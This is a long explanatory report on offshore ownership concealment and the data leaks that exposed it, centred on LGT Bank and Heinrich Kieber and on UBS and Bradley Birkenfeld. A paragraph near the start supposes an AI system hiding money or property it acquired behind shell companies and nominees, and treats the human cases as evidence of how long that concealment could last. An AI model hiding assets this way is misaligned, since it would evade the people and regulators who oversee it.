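# Offshore data leaks as evidence of how long ownership concealment lasts and how it breaks

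## How offshore ownership is hidden and who keeps the record of it

Offshore ownership means holding money or property through a company, trust or account outside the owner's country, usually in a place with low taxes and strong confidentiality. The person who actually controls or profits from the asset is its beneficial owner, even if the papers name someone else. Some beneficial owners go offshore for ordinary commercial reasons, but others want to hide their ownership, and an industry of banks, law firms and company agents sells them ways to do it.

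Since 2008, people inside and outside that industry have taken its client files and given them to tax authorities and journalists. A leak here means the unauthorised release of files that link owners to assets. Many of the files reached the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit organisation that shares them with newsrooms around the world. *Paradise leaked* (Lehne and Zhuang, 2022) puts the number of documents leaked by then at more than 40 million. These documents provide a large sample of exposed secrets for studying how long hidden ownership lasts and what ends it. The sample leaves out owners whose secrets were never exposed, so how well it represents hidden ownership as a whole depends on how many such owners there are.

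The same question has come up about artificial intelligence, because an AI system that acquired money or property might hide its ownership as human owners do, through companies and people who agree to appear as the owners. Nobody has a record of such cases, so human cases are the nearest evidence of how long the concealment might last.

### From the client to the bank account

Suppose a surgeon in Madrid wants to hide her ownership of two million euros. She first asks an intermediary, perhaps her private banker or lawyer, to order a company from a specialist firm. The intermediary knows who she is and keeps a file containing her passport, letters and bills. Respectable firms act as intermediaries. According to ICIJ's *Leaked records reveal offshore holdings of China's elite*, PricewaterhouseCoopers and UBS were among the intermediaries for Chinese clients, and Credit Suisse helped Wen Jiabao's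 son create a company in the British Virgin Islands while his father was leading China.

The intermediary turns to an offshore service provider, which is a law firm, trust company or agent that forms and administers companies for clients elsewhere. The provider's file may contain the surgeon's name or only her lawyer's, because providers varied in what they recorded. ICIJ found that Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose files became the Panama Papers, often failed to collect the real owners' names and relied on banks and other intermediaries to keep track of them. Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust, two providers whose files had leaked earlier, kept more ownership information in their databases.

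The provider then registers a shell company, which has no staff or business and exists to hold assets or move money. If the registry asks for directors and shareholders, the provider supplies nominees, who are people or firms that lend their names in place of the beneficial owner's. A nominee director controls the company only on paper. Anyone who searches the registry finds only the nominees, and the registry's officials may not know who the beneficial owner is either.

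On paper, the surgeon has handed her company to strangers, so she needs another document to get control back. One such document is a power of attorney, which can authorise her to manage the company without limit, sign its contracts, and borrow or lend in its name. Hiding her ownership has therefore created a document that ties her to the company, and the provider has a copy. ICIJ's staff often found ownership information in power-of-attorney letters, emails and internal notes.

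The bank account comes last. It is in the company's name, so a stranger who sees a transfer sees only the company. The bank's compliance staff, who work to keep criminal money out, should ask who is behind the company, and they record the answer and any doubts they have. A recent leak came from files of this kind. Cyprus Mail's *Deutsche Bank leaks* (2026) reports that *Der Spiegel* traced most of the material to a Deutsche Bank department for difficult transactions and sensitive customers, where staff recommended whether to start, continue or end dealings with a client.

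The intermediary now knows who the surgeon is, the bank should know, and the provider may know. Each of them is a record holder, meaning anyone whose files link a beneficial owner to an asset. They need the record because the intermediary has to bill her, and the bank has to know whose instructions to follow and what to tell a supervisor who asks. Her secret therefore depends on the discretion of two or three firms and everyone who works for them, now or later.

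The owner can add a layer by making another company, or a trust, the shareholder of the first company. In a trust, the settlor transfers assets to a trustee, who holds legal title and administers them for the beneficiaries. ICIJ notes that the beneficiaries sometimes do not know of their own role. The extra layer prevents a searcher who has found only one file from identifying the owner, but whoever administers that layer also opens a file. Bearer shares come closer to eliminating the record, because they belong to whoever physically holds the certificate. Many countries have banned them on the ground that they make tax evasion and money laundering easier.

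A record can also be false. UA.News' *From Abramovich to Usmanov* describes work by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and its partners on Cyprus Confidential, a leak of corporate files from Cyprus. The reporters identified more than a thousand documents, dated between 1999 and 2013, that someone may have backdated. They say that some papers dated 2003 were created at least two years later. According to these papers, a Cypriot company linked to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich was only holding about $2 billion for a company in the British Virgin Islands. Abramovich says that he took independent professional advice and followed it, and his lawyers deny that he had any part in tax evasion. A leaked file is evidence of what a record holder wrote down, and its date may be part of the concealment, so anyone measuring how long an owner stayed hidden has to allow for false dates.

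### Hidden from whom

Concealment means hiding the link between owner and asset from officials, the public, or both. If the surgeon reports her company to the Spanish tax authority and pays what she owes, officials know she owns it, but her neighbours still can't find her in the registry. Much offshore ownership is legal and declared in this way. Mondaq's *Panama Papers 10th Anniversary* (2026), a trade article for tax advisers, reports that the US tax authority closed a number of cases arising from the 2021 Pandora Papers leak because the taxpayers had complied.

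Premium Times' *10 Years On* (2026) points out that using a shell company is not unlawful in itself, and that many people and firms have legitimate purposes for one. Some Nigerian officeholders in the Panama Papers, however, had not declared their offshore assets to the Code of Conduct Bureau, as Nigerian law requires. On paper, their companies look the same as those of owners who had declared them. Lehne and Zhuang caution at the outset that nobody can separate the legitimate uses from the illegal ones in the leaked data without further information.

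Governments have tried to reduce concealment by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to a register. Transparency International's *Panama Papers* (2026) reports mixed results. The European Union required its members to set up public registers, and Nigeria built one of the most advanced in Africa, while other countries resisted or built weak ones. In the United States, court challenges and diluted rules weakened the law meant to make companies name their owners. Medina's *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* (2026) reports that the reforms politicians had promised were still falling short in New York and elsewhere. For many structures, the owner's name therefore still appears mainly in the private files of record holders.

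### How the link comes out

Hidden ownership can be exposed by an insider, an intruder or an investigation. An insider works or used to work for a record holder and takes its files. An intruder breaks into the record holder's systems from outside and copies the files. An investigation doesn't need a leak. A tax auditor, prosecutor or reporter starts with either the asset or the suspect and tries to link one to the other through witnesses, bank records and, where the law allows, court orders.

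An investigator usually has one owner in view, but an insider or intruder who copies a provider's whole filing system exposes careful and careless clients alike, including thousands whom nobody had cause to look at. The surgeon can lower her risk of an investigation by living modestly and quarrelling with nobody, but she can do very little to stop a disgruntled clerk from copying the files of a firm she has never visited.

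Official exposure occurs when an authority learns who the beneficial owner is, and public exposure occurs when the owner's name is published. A tax office that obtains a bank's client list may know the names for years before any newspaper does, and may never publish them. When files go to journalists, public exposure can come first. The Bureau probably learned of the Nigerian officeholders' undeclared companies from the press, as everyone else did. Concealment duration is the time from the start of the hidden ownership to whichever exposure came first.

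For most of the large leaks, the only evidence of how the files got out is what somebody has claimed. A source has reasons to call himself a whistleblower, and a firm that has lost its clients' files has reasons to blame hackers. In The Jakarta Post's *The deafening silence on offshore wealth* (2026), the journalists whom the Panama Papers source approached call him an anonymous whistleblower, which leaves open how he got the files. On the Pandora Papers, ICIJ says only that it does not comment on its sources and that it did not pay for the data.

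Accounts of offshore leaks usually start with the one at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, which the Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022) calls the first. That piece summarizes a study of the same title by Johannesen and Stolper (2017), which dates the leak's publication to February 2008. The table lists it with the main leaks that followed. Most of the details for the leaks of 2013 to 2021 come from ICIJ's *Data Sources*, and most of those for the files of ICBC, a Chinese state-controlled bank, come from Eurasia Review's *Chinese Loans Aimed At Influence*.

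| Leak | Made public | Record holder | Volume | Claimed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGT | 2008 | LGT Bank, Liechtenstein | customer files of one bank | insider, Heinrich Kieber |
| Offshore Leaks | 2013 | Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust | 2.5 million files | source not named |
| Panama Papers | April 2016 | Mossack Fonseca | 11.5 million files | anonymous "John Doe", a whistleblower according to the journalists |
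| Bahamas Leaks | September 2016 | Bahamas corporate registry | 1.3 million files | leak to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, source not named |
| Paradise Papers | 2017 | Appleby, Asiaciti Trust and government registries in 19 jurisdictions | 13.4 million files | leak to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, source not named |
| Pandora Papers | 2021 | 14 offshore service providers | 11.9 million records | no comment from ICIJ |
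| China Capital | 2026 | ICBC, London offices | nearly 5 million documents | not stated |
| Inside Deutsche Bank | November 2026 | Deutsche Bank | over 15 million emails and documents | whistleblowers, through an American lawyer |

Other leaks include the client data that Hervé Falciani took from HSBC's Swiss private bank. Stolper (2016) went through the front pages of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Zurich newspaper, from January 2008 to March 2016 and counted 11 data leaks among the important events for Swiss bank secrecy, or more than one a year. The count stops just before the Panama Papers.

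File counts are a poor measure of the number of people exposed. The Pandora leak contained nearly 12 million records, but ICIJ gathered the names of only about 29,000 beneficial owners, from 11 of the 14 providers. Two of the 14, Trident Trust and the Panamanian law firm Alcogal, accounted for about half of the files, according to figures in Vedomosti's *Как тайное становилось явным* (2026). The two leaks of 2026 differ from the rest in subject. The ICBC papers are mainly about lending, and the Deutsche Bank files are about which clients the bank should keep, so they contain information about hidden owners only where a banker had reason to write about one.

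### ICIJ's public database

Most outside researchers work from the Offshore Leaks Database, a free online index that ICIJ opened in June 2013 and last enlarged in May 2022. It combines the Offshore Leaks, Panama Papers, Bahamas Leaks, Paradise Papers and Pandora Papers. It lists more than 810,000 companies, trusts and foundations and more than 750,000 names of people and firms, with links to over 200 countries and territories. An entry connects an entity to its officers, intermediary and provider and their addresses, and often gives the dates of incorporation and closure.

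ICIJ leaves the documents out of its database, along with bank accounts, emails and financial transactions. When it announced the Panama Papers release, it said that parts of the data were private and of no interest to the public. As a result, researchers cannot tell from the database what a company owned, if anything. The database also contains duplicates because ICIJ generally did not merge similar names.

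The database lists 810,000 entities but reveals far fewer hidden owners. By ICIJ's count, more than 420,000 of the entities come from government corporate registries, in the Bahamas Leaks and the Paradise Papers, and some of those are ordinary local businesses. ICIJ could get directors' names from the Bahamas registry, but only some owners' names. ICIJ searched the Pandora Papers specifically for beneficial owners, but that portion adds only about 26,000 entities.

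The database is also not a representative sample of the offshore world, because it covers only the firms and registries whose files leaked. Lehne and Zhuang compared the number of leaked entities linked to each country with an independent estimate of its households' offshore wealth, and found a correlation of 0.56. Britain, Russia and Latvia had far more entities in the database than their offshore wealth would suggest. France, Germany and Italy, whose residents keep a large part of their offshore money in European havens, had fewer than expected.

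## Heinrich Kieber, LGT Bank and the trade in stolen client data

The LGT leak is one of the best-documented offshore leaks because the thief, the bank, several courts and a US Senate committee left accounts of it. Heinrich Kieber took the files in or before 2002, Germany bought them in 2006, and the clients found out in 2008. By then, other people with access to client files could see that governments would buy such data.

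### The theft and the letter to the prince

Kieber, a computer technician from Liechtenstein, bought an apartment in Barcelona in 1996 with a cheque he couldn't cover, resold it about a month later and fled Spain after a brief arrest. *Kieber Sale of Liechtenstein Data Triggers Backlash* (Katz and Gallu, 2008) reports that he was still wanted under an international arrest warrant in 2000 and that LGT hired him that year.

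He had started there as a temporary worker. Müller's *Gesucht: Die Petze* (2008), a profile of Kieber in the German magazine *Capital*, says that in late 1999 he joined a firm that scanned old client files for banks and paid its workers 25 francs an hour. About 25 of them worked at LGT Treuhand, the bank's trust company, where they took papers out of binders, removed the staples and scanned the pages. Banks wanted the work done because new money-laundering rules, meant to make clients easier to identify, required them to have quick electronic access to client records. The scanning put the trust company's archive on tapes that one person could carry.

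LGT took over the scanning team in April 2001. It had blocked the drives on the team's computers and kept the tapes in a secured room. Kieber still stole backup tapes, which he later said in court held the complete system, with all its programs and data. He also took some original papers. Nobody has established when he began stealing.

In October 2001 a Liechtenstein court ordered Kieber to pay the sellers of the Barcelona apartment the equivalent of 615,000 francs, and in November 2002 prosecutors charged him with aggravated fraud over the purchase. He lost his job and disappeared. Early in January 2003 he wrote to Prince Hans-Adam II, whose family owns LGT, and threatened to give the data to German and American authorities. In return for silence he wanted two passports in new names, a special prosecutor and a special panel of judges. The prince gave the letter to the prosecutor, who added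 a charge of attempted coercion.

LGT tried to get the data back by helping Kieber. It persuaded him to come home, paid for his lawyer and put him up in an apartment in Vaduz, and he handed over four data carriers. In October 2003 a court sentenced him to four years in prison, but in January 2004 an appeal court reduced this to a suspended one-year sentence. His lawyer told Katz and Gallu that the main intention in Liechtenstein was to get rid of him, ideally by sending him to the Australian outback.

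This bargain was weak because even if Kieber returned every tape he had stolen, LGT could not check whether he had kept a copy. He had held the tapes for months out of the bank's reach, and he did keep data.

### The sale to Germany and to other states

In January 2006 an informant offered Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, a list of 750 to 1,000 suspected tax evaders. The Irish Times' *Mystery remains as to who gave tax dodge tip-off* reports that the BND bought a DVD of the data for €4.2 million with the backing of the chancellery and the finance ministry. The BND passed the DVD to prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia. Most accounts give the same price, though Katz and Gallu put it at up to €5 million.

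When the affair became public, some officials doubted that Kieber was the seller. One told The Irish Times that the material included documents he had probably never had access to. This mattered to LGT because a different seller would have meant a second leak after the bank had tightened its security. LGT insisted that the Germans had only what Kieber took in 2002, and later evidence supports the bank. Kieber gave a recorded statement to US Senate investigators, and the internal LGT papers they obtained date from the mid-1990s to 2002.

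On 14 February 2008 German investigators searched the villa of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, and led him out in front of television cameras. He resigned, and DW's *Tax Fraud Conviction* (2009) reports that he confessed to evading €966,000 in tax and received a suspended two-year sentence and a fine of just under €1 million. He was the best known of 600 to 700 German taxpayers in the data. Officials had learned of these clients in 2006, two years before any of them had reason to suspect it, and most were never publicly identified.

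Other governments followed within days. On 26 February 2008 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced action against more than 100 American taxpayers, and Britain, Italy, France, Spain and Australia made similar announcements the same day. Italy's Blitz Quotidiano, reporting on an interview Kieber gave to the magazine *Stern*, says that he sold the data to Germany and 12 other states. He could sell it repeatedly because he still had the data after each sale. He did not charge the Senate investigators for their papers, but a lawyer in Washington worked on collecting the reward Kieber might be owed under American tax law.

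Sources disagree about how many people Kieber exposed. LGT counted about 1,400 clients, and Worldcrunch says 5,800. Some of the gap may exist because they count different things. ABA Journal's *Spy Saga Sparked Liechtenstein Tax Probe* repeats a Reuters description of the 1,400 as "client relations", and one relation could cover a whole family and its foundations.

Kieber then went into hiding under a new identity that he said several secret services had arranged. Worldcrunch reports that journalists from the *Australian Financial Review* found him about three years after the Zumwinkel raid, living on Australia's Gold Coast as Daniel Wolf, an Austrian financier in early retirement. He then disappeared again. Liechtensteinische Landespolizei's *Wanted Person* (2008), the police notice seeking his arrest for economic espionage and data theft, was still online in June 2026.

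### What the files contained

*Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest description of the files. It is based on more than 12,000 pages of LGT documents about clients with American connections. In 2001 and 2002, LGT's trust office managed more than 3,000 offshore entities with about $7 billion in assets. Some of the American clients seem to have had legitimate reasons for their accounts, but LGT had not reported to the IRS any of the accounts the investigators examined.

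LGT usually used Liechtenstein foundations, which work much like trusts. A founder supplies the assets, a council administers them, and the beneficiaries are often named only in separate by-laws. The bank account is in the foundation's name. LGT appeared to treat the foundation as the account's beneficial owner, even when LGT's own staff had set up the foundation for an American.

LGT had signed an agreement with the United States under the Qualified Intermediary programme, which took effect in 2001. Foreign banks in the programme reported on Americans who held US securities, and in exchange they didn't have to name their other clients. A client could stay out of the reports by selling the US securities, or by holding them through a foreign entity that the bank counted as the owner. James Marsh, a Florida building contractor, did both. His foundations were foreign, and in October 2000 he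 and a son told LGT to sell their US securities, apart from some tax-exempt bonds. By 2007 his four foundations, two of which LGT had set up, held more than $49 million.

Other arrangements hid money as it moved. For the foundation of Richard Chong, a Californian venture capitalist, LGT acquired a company with a mailing address in Samoa and routed nearly all deposits and withdrawals through it. Anyone who found a payment would see the Samoan address but not the foundation. William Wu of New York used a similar arrangement to sell his house to himself. The buyer was a British Virgin Islands company owned by a Bahamian company, which belonged to Wu's foundation.

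LGT also tried to leave no trace of its contacts with clients. It sent the Marshes no mail in the United States and gave them a code phrase, "Friends of J.N.", for getting in touch. When the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations presented its findings at a hearing, its chairman, Carl Levin, read out an LGT instruction to call one client only from public phone booths, preferably outside Liechtenstein. The Marsh foundations' papers included a "flee clause", which let the council move a foundation abroad or dissolve it if political or legal events put its assets at risk.

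All of this could defeat a tax inspector working from outside, but LGT had written down how it was done. Marsh had signed letters of wishes saying he wanted his wife and children to benefit, although a later version of the formal documents described only a class of possible beneficiaries. Wu's sister had a foundation that owned a Samoan company through bearer shares. The Subcommittee's exhibits on the Wu accounts include a bearer share certificate and a handwritten chart of what one of the foundations owned.

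The most elaborate case concerned the Australian businessman Frank Lowy. According to LGT's notes, he told the bank that he wanted to hide a foundation's assets from the Australian tax authorities. A lawyer signed the papers in the family's place. The papers left the beneficiaries unnamed and gave the power to name them to the last company in which a certain Delaware corporation held stock. LGT's internal documents listed Lowy and his three sons as the beneficiaries, which the bank had to know to serve them. In 2001, it telephoned one of the sons twice to confirm instructions to move the money and recorded one of the calls.

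LGT sent about $68 million to a Geneva bank in December 2001 and dissolved the foundation. LGT still had the family's file when Kieber copied the archive, so his data exposed the family more than six years after it had left. The leak could expose any client who had a file at the time of copying, even if the account had closed, but not a client who joined LGT in 2003.

### The clients nobody warned

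LGT knew by January 2003 that Kieber had taken client data. The clients heard nothing until 2008. That year LGT wrote to one of them, Chong, to apologise and give him the names of several American lawyers.

LGT did not warn its clients partly because it believed it had recovered the data. It also had a commercial reason to say nothing, since its clients were paying for secrecy and would have left for competitors if it had admitted that a temporary worker had taken the archive. After January 2006 the German authorities also knew, but they had reason to keep quiet because a suspect who learned of the purchase could destroy papers or confess before the police arrived.

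Taxpayers who voluntarily disclose hidden assets to the tax authority usually receive a lower penalty, but only if they come forward before the authority has found the assets. A property developer from Bad Homburg sued LGT Treuhand over this lost opportunity. A German court had given him a suspended two-year sentence and fined him €7.3 million. He argued that he would have reported himself and avoided the fine if the bank had told him about the data theft.

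A court in Vaduz agreed with the developer. DW's *Fair warning* (2010) reports that the court ordered LGT Treuhand to pay him €7.3 million, the amount of the fine, out of the €13 million he had asked for. It refused to make the company cover his €6.3 million in back tax, which he had owed whether or not anyone stole the files.

Before the Vaduz court's ruling, a bank that lost client data could keep quiet and hope that the thief did too. If other courts followed the ruling, a bank that didn't warn its clients would be liable for their fines when the data surfaced, so warning them would be cheaper. But some clients might then report themselves, so a rule meant to protect hidden owners would also lead more of them to give up their concealment.

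Another Liechtenstein bank, Liechtensteinische Landesbank, admitted in February 2008 that blackmailers had been extorting money from it since 2003, using records of German clients that a former employee had stolen. Parmee (2008), in *LLB Blackmail Trial Starts in Germany*, reports estimates that the bank paid as much as €9 million, more than twice what the BND paid Kieber. A leak can therefore go years without exposing any clients if the bank will pay more for the files than other buyers, and dating the leak from its first news report misses that period.

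### The market after Kieber

Germany paid Kieber €4.2 million for data on 600 to 700 German taxpayers, or roughly €6,000 to €7,000 a name. It recovered the money quickly, since the Bad Homburg developer's fine and back tax alone came to €13.6 million, more than three times the price of the disc. Müller quotes the finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, calling the purchase the best deal of his life.

Other purchases followed. Blevins Franks' *Liechtenstein's Stolen Tax Data Paves Way For Compensation Claims* mentions that Germany paid €2.5 million for the names of 1,500 suspected evaders at an unnamed Swiss bank, or less than €1,700 a name. North Rhine-Westphalia became the most active buyer among the German states. Governments later sought data that journalists already had. Denmark announced in 2016 that it would buy Panama Papers material on several hundred Danish taxpayers from an anonymous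 seller, and Germany's federal criminal police bought a set of the Panama files in 2017. ICIJ and its partners don't give governments their raw files, so tax offices that wanted them had to get them from another source.

Buying stolen data can also lead people who are not on the disc to disclose their accounts. After the Zumwinkel raid, a German with money at any bank in Liechtenstein had to consider whether a clerk there had sold his file too. He could not find out, and if he waited until investigators came, he would lose the chance to report himself. German tax offices received more voluntary disclosures of Liechtenstein money after the raid, but the purchase can't explain the whole rise, because the arrest on live television and the political pressure on Liechtenstein came at the same time. In 2009 Britain and Liechtenstein agreed to let about 5,000 British customers of Liechtenstein banks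 come forward and pay reduced penalties, which gave them a reason to confess whether or not they feared a leak.

These disclosures matter for measuring how long secrets last. A client who reports himself because of a leak at another bank has revealed his secret to the authorities, but his name appears in no leaked file. A count based only on the LGT data would omit him and so understate how many secrets the theft ended.

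### Whether states should pay

Liechtenstein's government condemned Germany's purchase of the data, and Hereditary Prince Alois called the investigation illegal. The president of the Swiss banking federation, Pierre Mirabaud, compared Germany's methods to those of the Gestapo and then apologised. Some German critics objected that a foreign intelligence service should not buy tax records, and others disliked the state making a convicted fraudster rich.

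The best argument for paying is that the lawful routes did not work. A German tax office that followed proper procedures would have learned nothing about an LGT foundation. The European Union had introduced an exchange of information on savings in 2005, but it covered only accounts that individuals held in their own names, which excluded foundations. Liechtenstein was also allowed to send a share of the tax it collected without naming anyone. When the Senate investigators asked LGT how many accounts it had for American clients, the bank replied that secrecy law forbade it to say.

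But a state that buys stolen files gives people a reason to steal more. Kieber's theft is weak evidence of this, because he wanted leverage over his fraud trial and approached the prince three years before anyone approached the BND. The thief at Liechtensteinische Landesbank seems to have planned to use his data for blackmail. Neither man needed a government buyer to make the theft worthwhile. After February 2008, though, any bank employee could read what the BND had paid. Stolper's count of 11 data leaks in about eight years is consistent with the price attracting sellers, but equally consistent with newspapers starting to report thefts that banks used to settle in private.

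Stolen data may also be unreliable, since a thief who sells a list could add names to it. In the LGT case, investigators had ways to check. By late February 2008, German prosecutors said their inquiry had already caught 163 people, according to *Liechtenstein in data theft probe*, a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. Zumwinkel confessed, and the Marsh family began negotiating with the IRS. A false entry would have led to a search that found nothing, which would have been serious for the person searched but would have given prosecutors little basis for a conviction.

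The residents of a home searched on the basis of the Liechtenstein data complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which let the search stand in November 2010. It held that prosecutors could use the data to establish the initial suspicion required for a warrant, even if someone had broken the law to obtain it. The court did not need to decide whether the purchase was lawful, because German law does not automatically bar evidence gathered in breach of the rules.

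Sellers still risked prosecution in the country they had taken the data from. In 2011 a Swiss court gave a former Credit Suisse employee a suspended two-year sentence over client data that had gone to North Rhine-Westphalia, and the following year Switzerland issued arrest warrants for three of that state's tax officials. But Germany refused in 2009 to help Liechtenstein prosecute Kieber. An informant who reached the buying country could therefore expect protection while he stayed there.

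### From buying discs to paying rewards

A government can also pay informants a share of what it recovers. A 2006 American law entitles informants in large tax cases to 15 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Kieber's lawyer was pursuing a claim under this law in 2008, and the United States later paid a far larger sum to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker. Britain's tax authority, which had also paid for Liechtenstein data, adopted a similar scheme in November 2025, offering 15 to 30 per cent of the tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million.

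Buying data and paying rewards suit different informants. When a government buys data, it pays before it knows how much the data will bring in, and the seller can then disappear. Someone who claims a reward has to identify himself to the tax authority and wait until it has collected the tax, which can take years. Rewards therefore suit an employee who came by the information through his work better than a thief in hiding.

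A percentage reward also gives an employee a financial reason to inform on a single rich client. Thirty per cent of the Bad Homburg developer's back tax would have been about €1.9 million, nearly half of what Germany paid for all the names it bought. An employee would need only one file to earn a reward on that scale, whereas selling a disc required access to the whole archive, as Kieber had.

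## Bradley Birkenfeld at UBS and Hervé Falciani at HSBC

In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a UBS banker who later collected an American reward, told American investigators about his clients and how his department worked. Unlike Kieber, he had not taken an archive, and the United States used its power over UBS to get thousands of names that he could not have supplied. Hervé Falciani, a computer engineer at HSBC's private bank in Geneva, copied the client files, so governments could get them without the bank's cooperation.

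### What Birkenfeld saw

Birkenfeld, an American, started in Swiss private banking in 1996 and joined UBS in Geneva in 2001. His job was to bring in new money from rich Americans, $40 million to $50 million a year by his rough estimate. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in a sworn deposition that UBS had about 25 bankers doing this work in Geneva, 50 in Zurich and five to ten in Lugano. They flew to the United States several times a year and looked for clients at art fairs, yacht races and wine tastings, often with tickets from the bank.

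UBS officially prohibited nearly all of this. Its Swiss offices had no licence to sell securities or banking services in America, and from 2002 its written rules barred staff from looking for clients or discussing portfolios there. Management still paid for the trips. At a hearing of the Subcommittee in March 2009, Senator Levin read from an internal UBS report of 2004. According to the report, 32 bankers had each spent about 30 days in the United States over the previous year and seen four clients a day, which amounts to about 3,800 client visits.

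The bankers tried to leave no records in America. Most clients had UBS hold their statements in Geneva, for 500 francs a year. They read the statements when they visited and handed them back for shredding. Some bankers travelled with encrypted laptops, and one had his assistant copy account figures by hand under code names and send them by courier to his hotel. In a UBS training paper, staff had to say what they would do if an FBI agent stopped them one morning with questions about a client. Birkenfeld once bought diamonds with a client's Swiss money and carried them into the United States in a toothpaste tube.

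Like LGT, UBS had joined the Qualified Intermediary programme, and its clients got round the programme in the same way. In 2001 they sold more than $2 billion of American securities, and about 250 of them moved money into new accounts in the names of foreign companies, trusts and foundations. In November 2002 the bank wrote to American clients that it would "under no circumstances" reveal their identity if they avoided US securities.

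In July 2008 UBS told the Subcommittee that it had about 20,000 Swiss accounts for American clients, of which 19,000 were undeclared, meaning that the bank had not reported them to the IRS. The usual figure of $18 billion covers all 20,000 because UBS could not separate the two groups, though it said that most of the money was in the undeclared accounts. The 2004 report, however, had counted 52,000 undeclared "account relationships", and by March 2009 UBS reported about 47,000 undeclared accounts, including those of Americans living abroad. None of these figures is a count of clients, since one client could have several accounts.

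### How one banker's testimony produced thousands of names

Birkenfeld says that a colleague showed him the bank's travel rules in May 2005 and that they contradicted his job description. He wrote to the legal and compliance departments, got no written answer and resigned that October. UBS replied that he had attended two training sessions on the rules in 2004. *UBS Whistleblower Gets Rewarded With Prison Time*, a sympathetic column by Woolner, adds that the bank withheld a promised bonus and sent letters warning that he could be prosecuted if he broke client confidentiality.

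After leaving UBS, Birkenfeld met his largest client, the Californian property developer Igor Olenicoff, in Liechtenstein and advised him to move his money to a bank there because the country had better secrecy laws. Olenicoff had about $200 million offshore.

In 2007 Birkenfeld went to the Justice Department. His lawyers asked for immunity and did not get it, but he talked to agents and prosecutors for three days and gave them documents. In October he also testified to the Subcommittee under subpoena. Prosecutors now had a witness to how UBS ran its American business, but they still did not know who most of the clients were.

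The tax treaty with Switzerland was little help. As the Swiss applied it, the IRS had to name the taxpayer it was asking about and show active deception, such as a forged document, which did not include simply hiding an account and paying no tax on it. At Switzerland's urging, the United States still made a treaty request in July 2008 for information about unnamed UBS clients. Six months later, the Swiss had approved the release of records on 12 accounts, and the account holders could still appeal.

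American law offered another route, the John Doe summons, which lets the IRS demand records about people it cannot name if a federal judge approves. The IRS must show that it is investigating an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for thinking members of the group may have broken tax law, and that it can't readily get the information elsewhere. An insider can supply the reasonable basis. On 19 June 2008 Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiring with Olenicoff and signed a statement that UBS managed $20 billion of undeclared American money. Eleven days later the government asked a court in Florida for a summons covering every American with an undeclared Swiss account at UBS between 2002 and 2007, and the judge approved it the next day.

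UBS could not hand over the names without breaking Swiss law. Mark Branson, a senior UBS executive, told the Subcommittee in 2009 that doing so would expose the bank's employees to prosecution in Switzerland. But UBS had more than 25,000 employees in the United States, and a criminal conviction there could have cost it far more than the Swiss accounts were worth.

The Justice Department used that threat in February 2009, and UBS accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The bank admitted taking part in a scheme to defraud the United States and agreed to pay $780 million. About $380 million of this was profit from the business, and the other $400 million was tax UBS should have withheld, plus interest. UBS also immediately handed over 250 to 300 names, after an emergency order from the Swiss financial regulator.

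The agreement left UBS free to fight the summons in court. But if it lost its appeals and still refused to produce the names, prosecutors could revive the criminal case and use the bank's admissions against it. Switzerland therefore had to choose between giving up some of its secrecy and seeing its largest bank go on trial.

In August 2009 the United States and Switzerland settled, with Switzerland agreeing to process a new treaty request covering about 4,450 accounts. The criteria extended the definition of tax fraud to include large accounts left undeclared for years. A Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that this went beyond the treaty, and most of the files could not be handed over until the Swiss parliament approved the agreement that June. The IRS withdrew the summons later that year.

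The 4,450 accounts were less than a tenth of the 47,000 that UBS had counted. ABC News' *Ex-UBS banker turned tax evasion informant gets 40-month sentence* gives an official estimate that the IRS would get about 10,000 names, more than twice as many as the Swiss would hand over. Part of the difference would come from clients reporting themselves. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2009), anyone whose name reached the IRS through the Swiss process could no longer use voluntary disclosure. Clients did not know whose accounts were among the 4,450, so they faced the same choice as Germans with money in Liechtenstein after the Zumwinkel raid. The IRS counted about 14,700 disclosures of foreign accounts in its 2009 programme, from customers of many banks.

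This method can work even against a bank with no American branch. American prosecutors charged Wegelin, a small Swiss bank that had taken in clients leaving UBS, in 2012. Wegelin had no branch in America, but it had cleared dollar payments through an account at UBS in Connecticut, and the authorities seized the balance. It pleaded guilty and closed in 2013. A bank that didn't handle dollars would be harder to reach, but it would be of little use to most wealthy clients.

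### Forty months in prison and a $104 million reward

At the August 2009 sentencing, the lead prosecutor, Kevin Downing, said he doubted that the government would have discovered the fraud without Birkenfeld. The IRS had already found Olenicoff's assets by 2007, so it could catch individual clients. Downing's point is more convincing for the scheme as a whole, because investigators would not have learned from Olenicoff's accounts alone that UBS had thousands of similar accounts.

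The judge nevertheless gave Birkenfeld 40 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 30 months and Birkenfeld for probation, according to Hurdle and Stempel (2010). Prosecutors complained that he had told them about everyone's conduct except his own. GlobalPost's *Telling Swiss secrets* (2016) reports that Downing wanted Birkenfeld's full client list and Birkenfeld wasn't prepared to give it. He had not named Olenicoff when he met the Justice Department in June 2007.

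Birkenfeld's lawyers accused the prosecutors of misleading the court about this, in a letter published by the National Whistleblower Center (2019), an advocacy group. His supporters say he needed a subpoena to name clients without breaking Swiss law, and that the Justice Department would not give him one. The record partly supports them, because he discussed Olenicoff in his Senate deposition that October, after the Subcommittee had subpoenaed him. But a wish to stay within Swiss law doesn't explain why he helped Olenicoff move the money to Liechtenstein in 2005.

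Birkenfeld's sentence looked harsh next to those of the people who had owned the money. Olenicoff paid $52 million in tax, interest and penalties and received two years' probation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Highlights Tax Enforcement Results* lists two UBS clients who went to prison, one for two months and the other for three. Banker & Tradesman's *Prosecution of UBS Informant Seen Backfiring on U.S* reported the fear that the case would keep other bankers quiet. Anyone who knows enough to expose a bank's secret accounts has probably helped to run them, and Birkenfeld's treatment suggested that such a person should get written immunity before speaking up.

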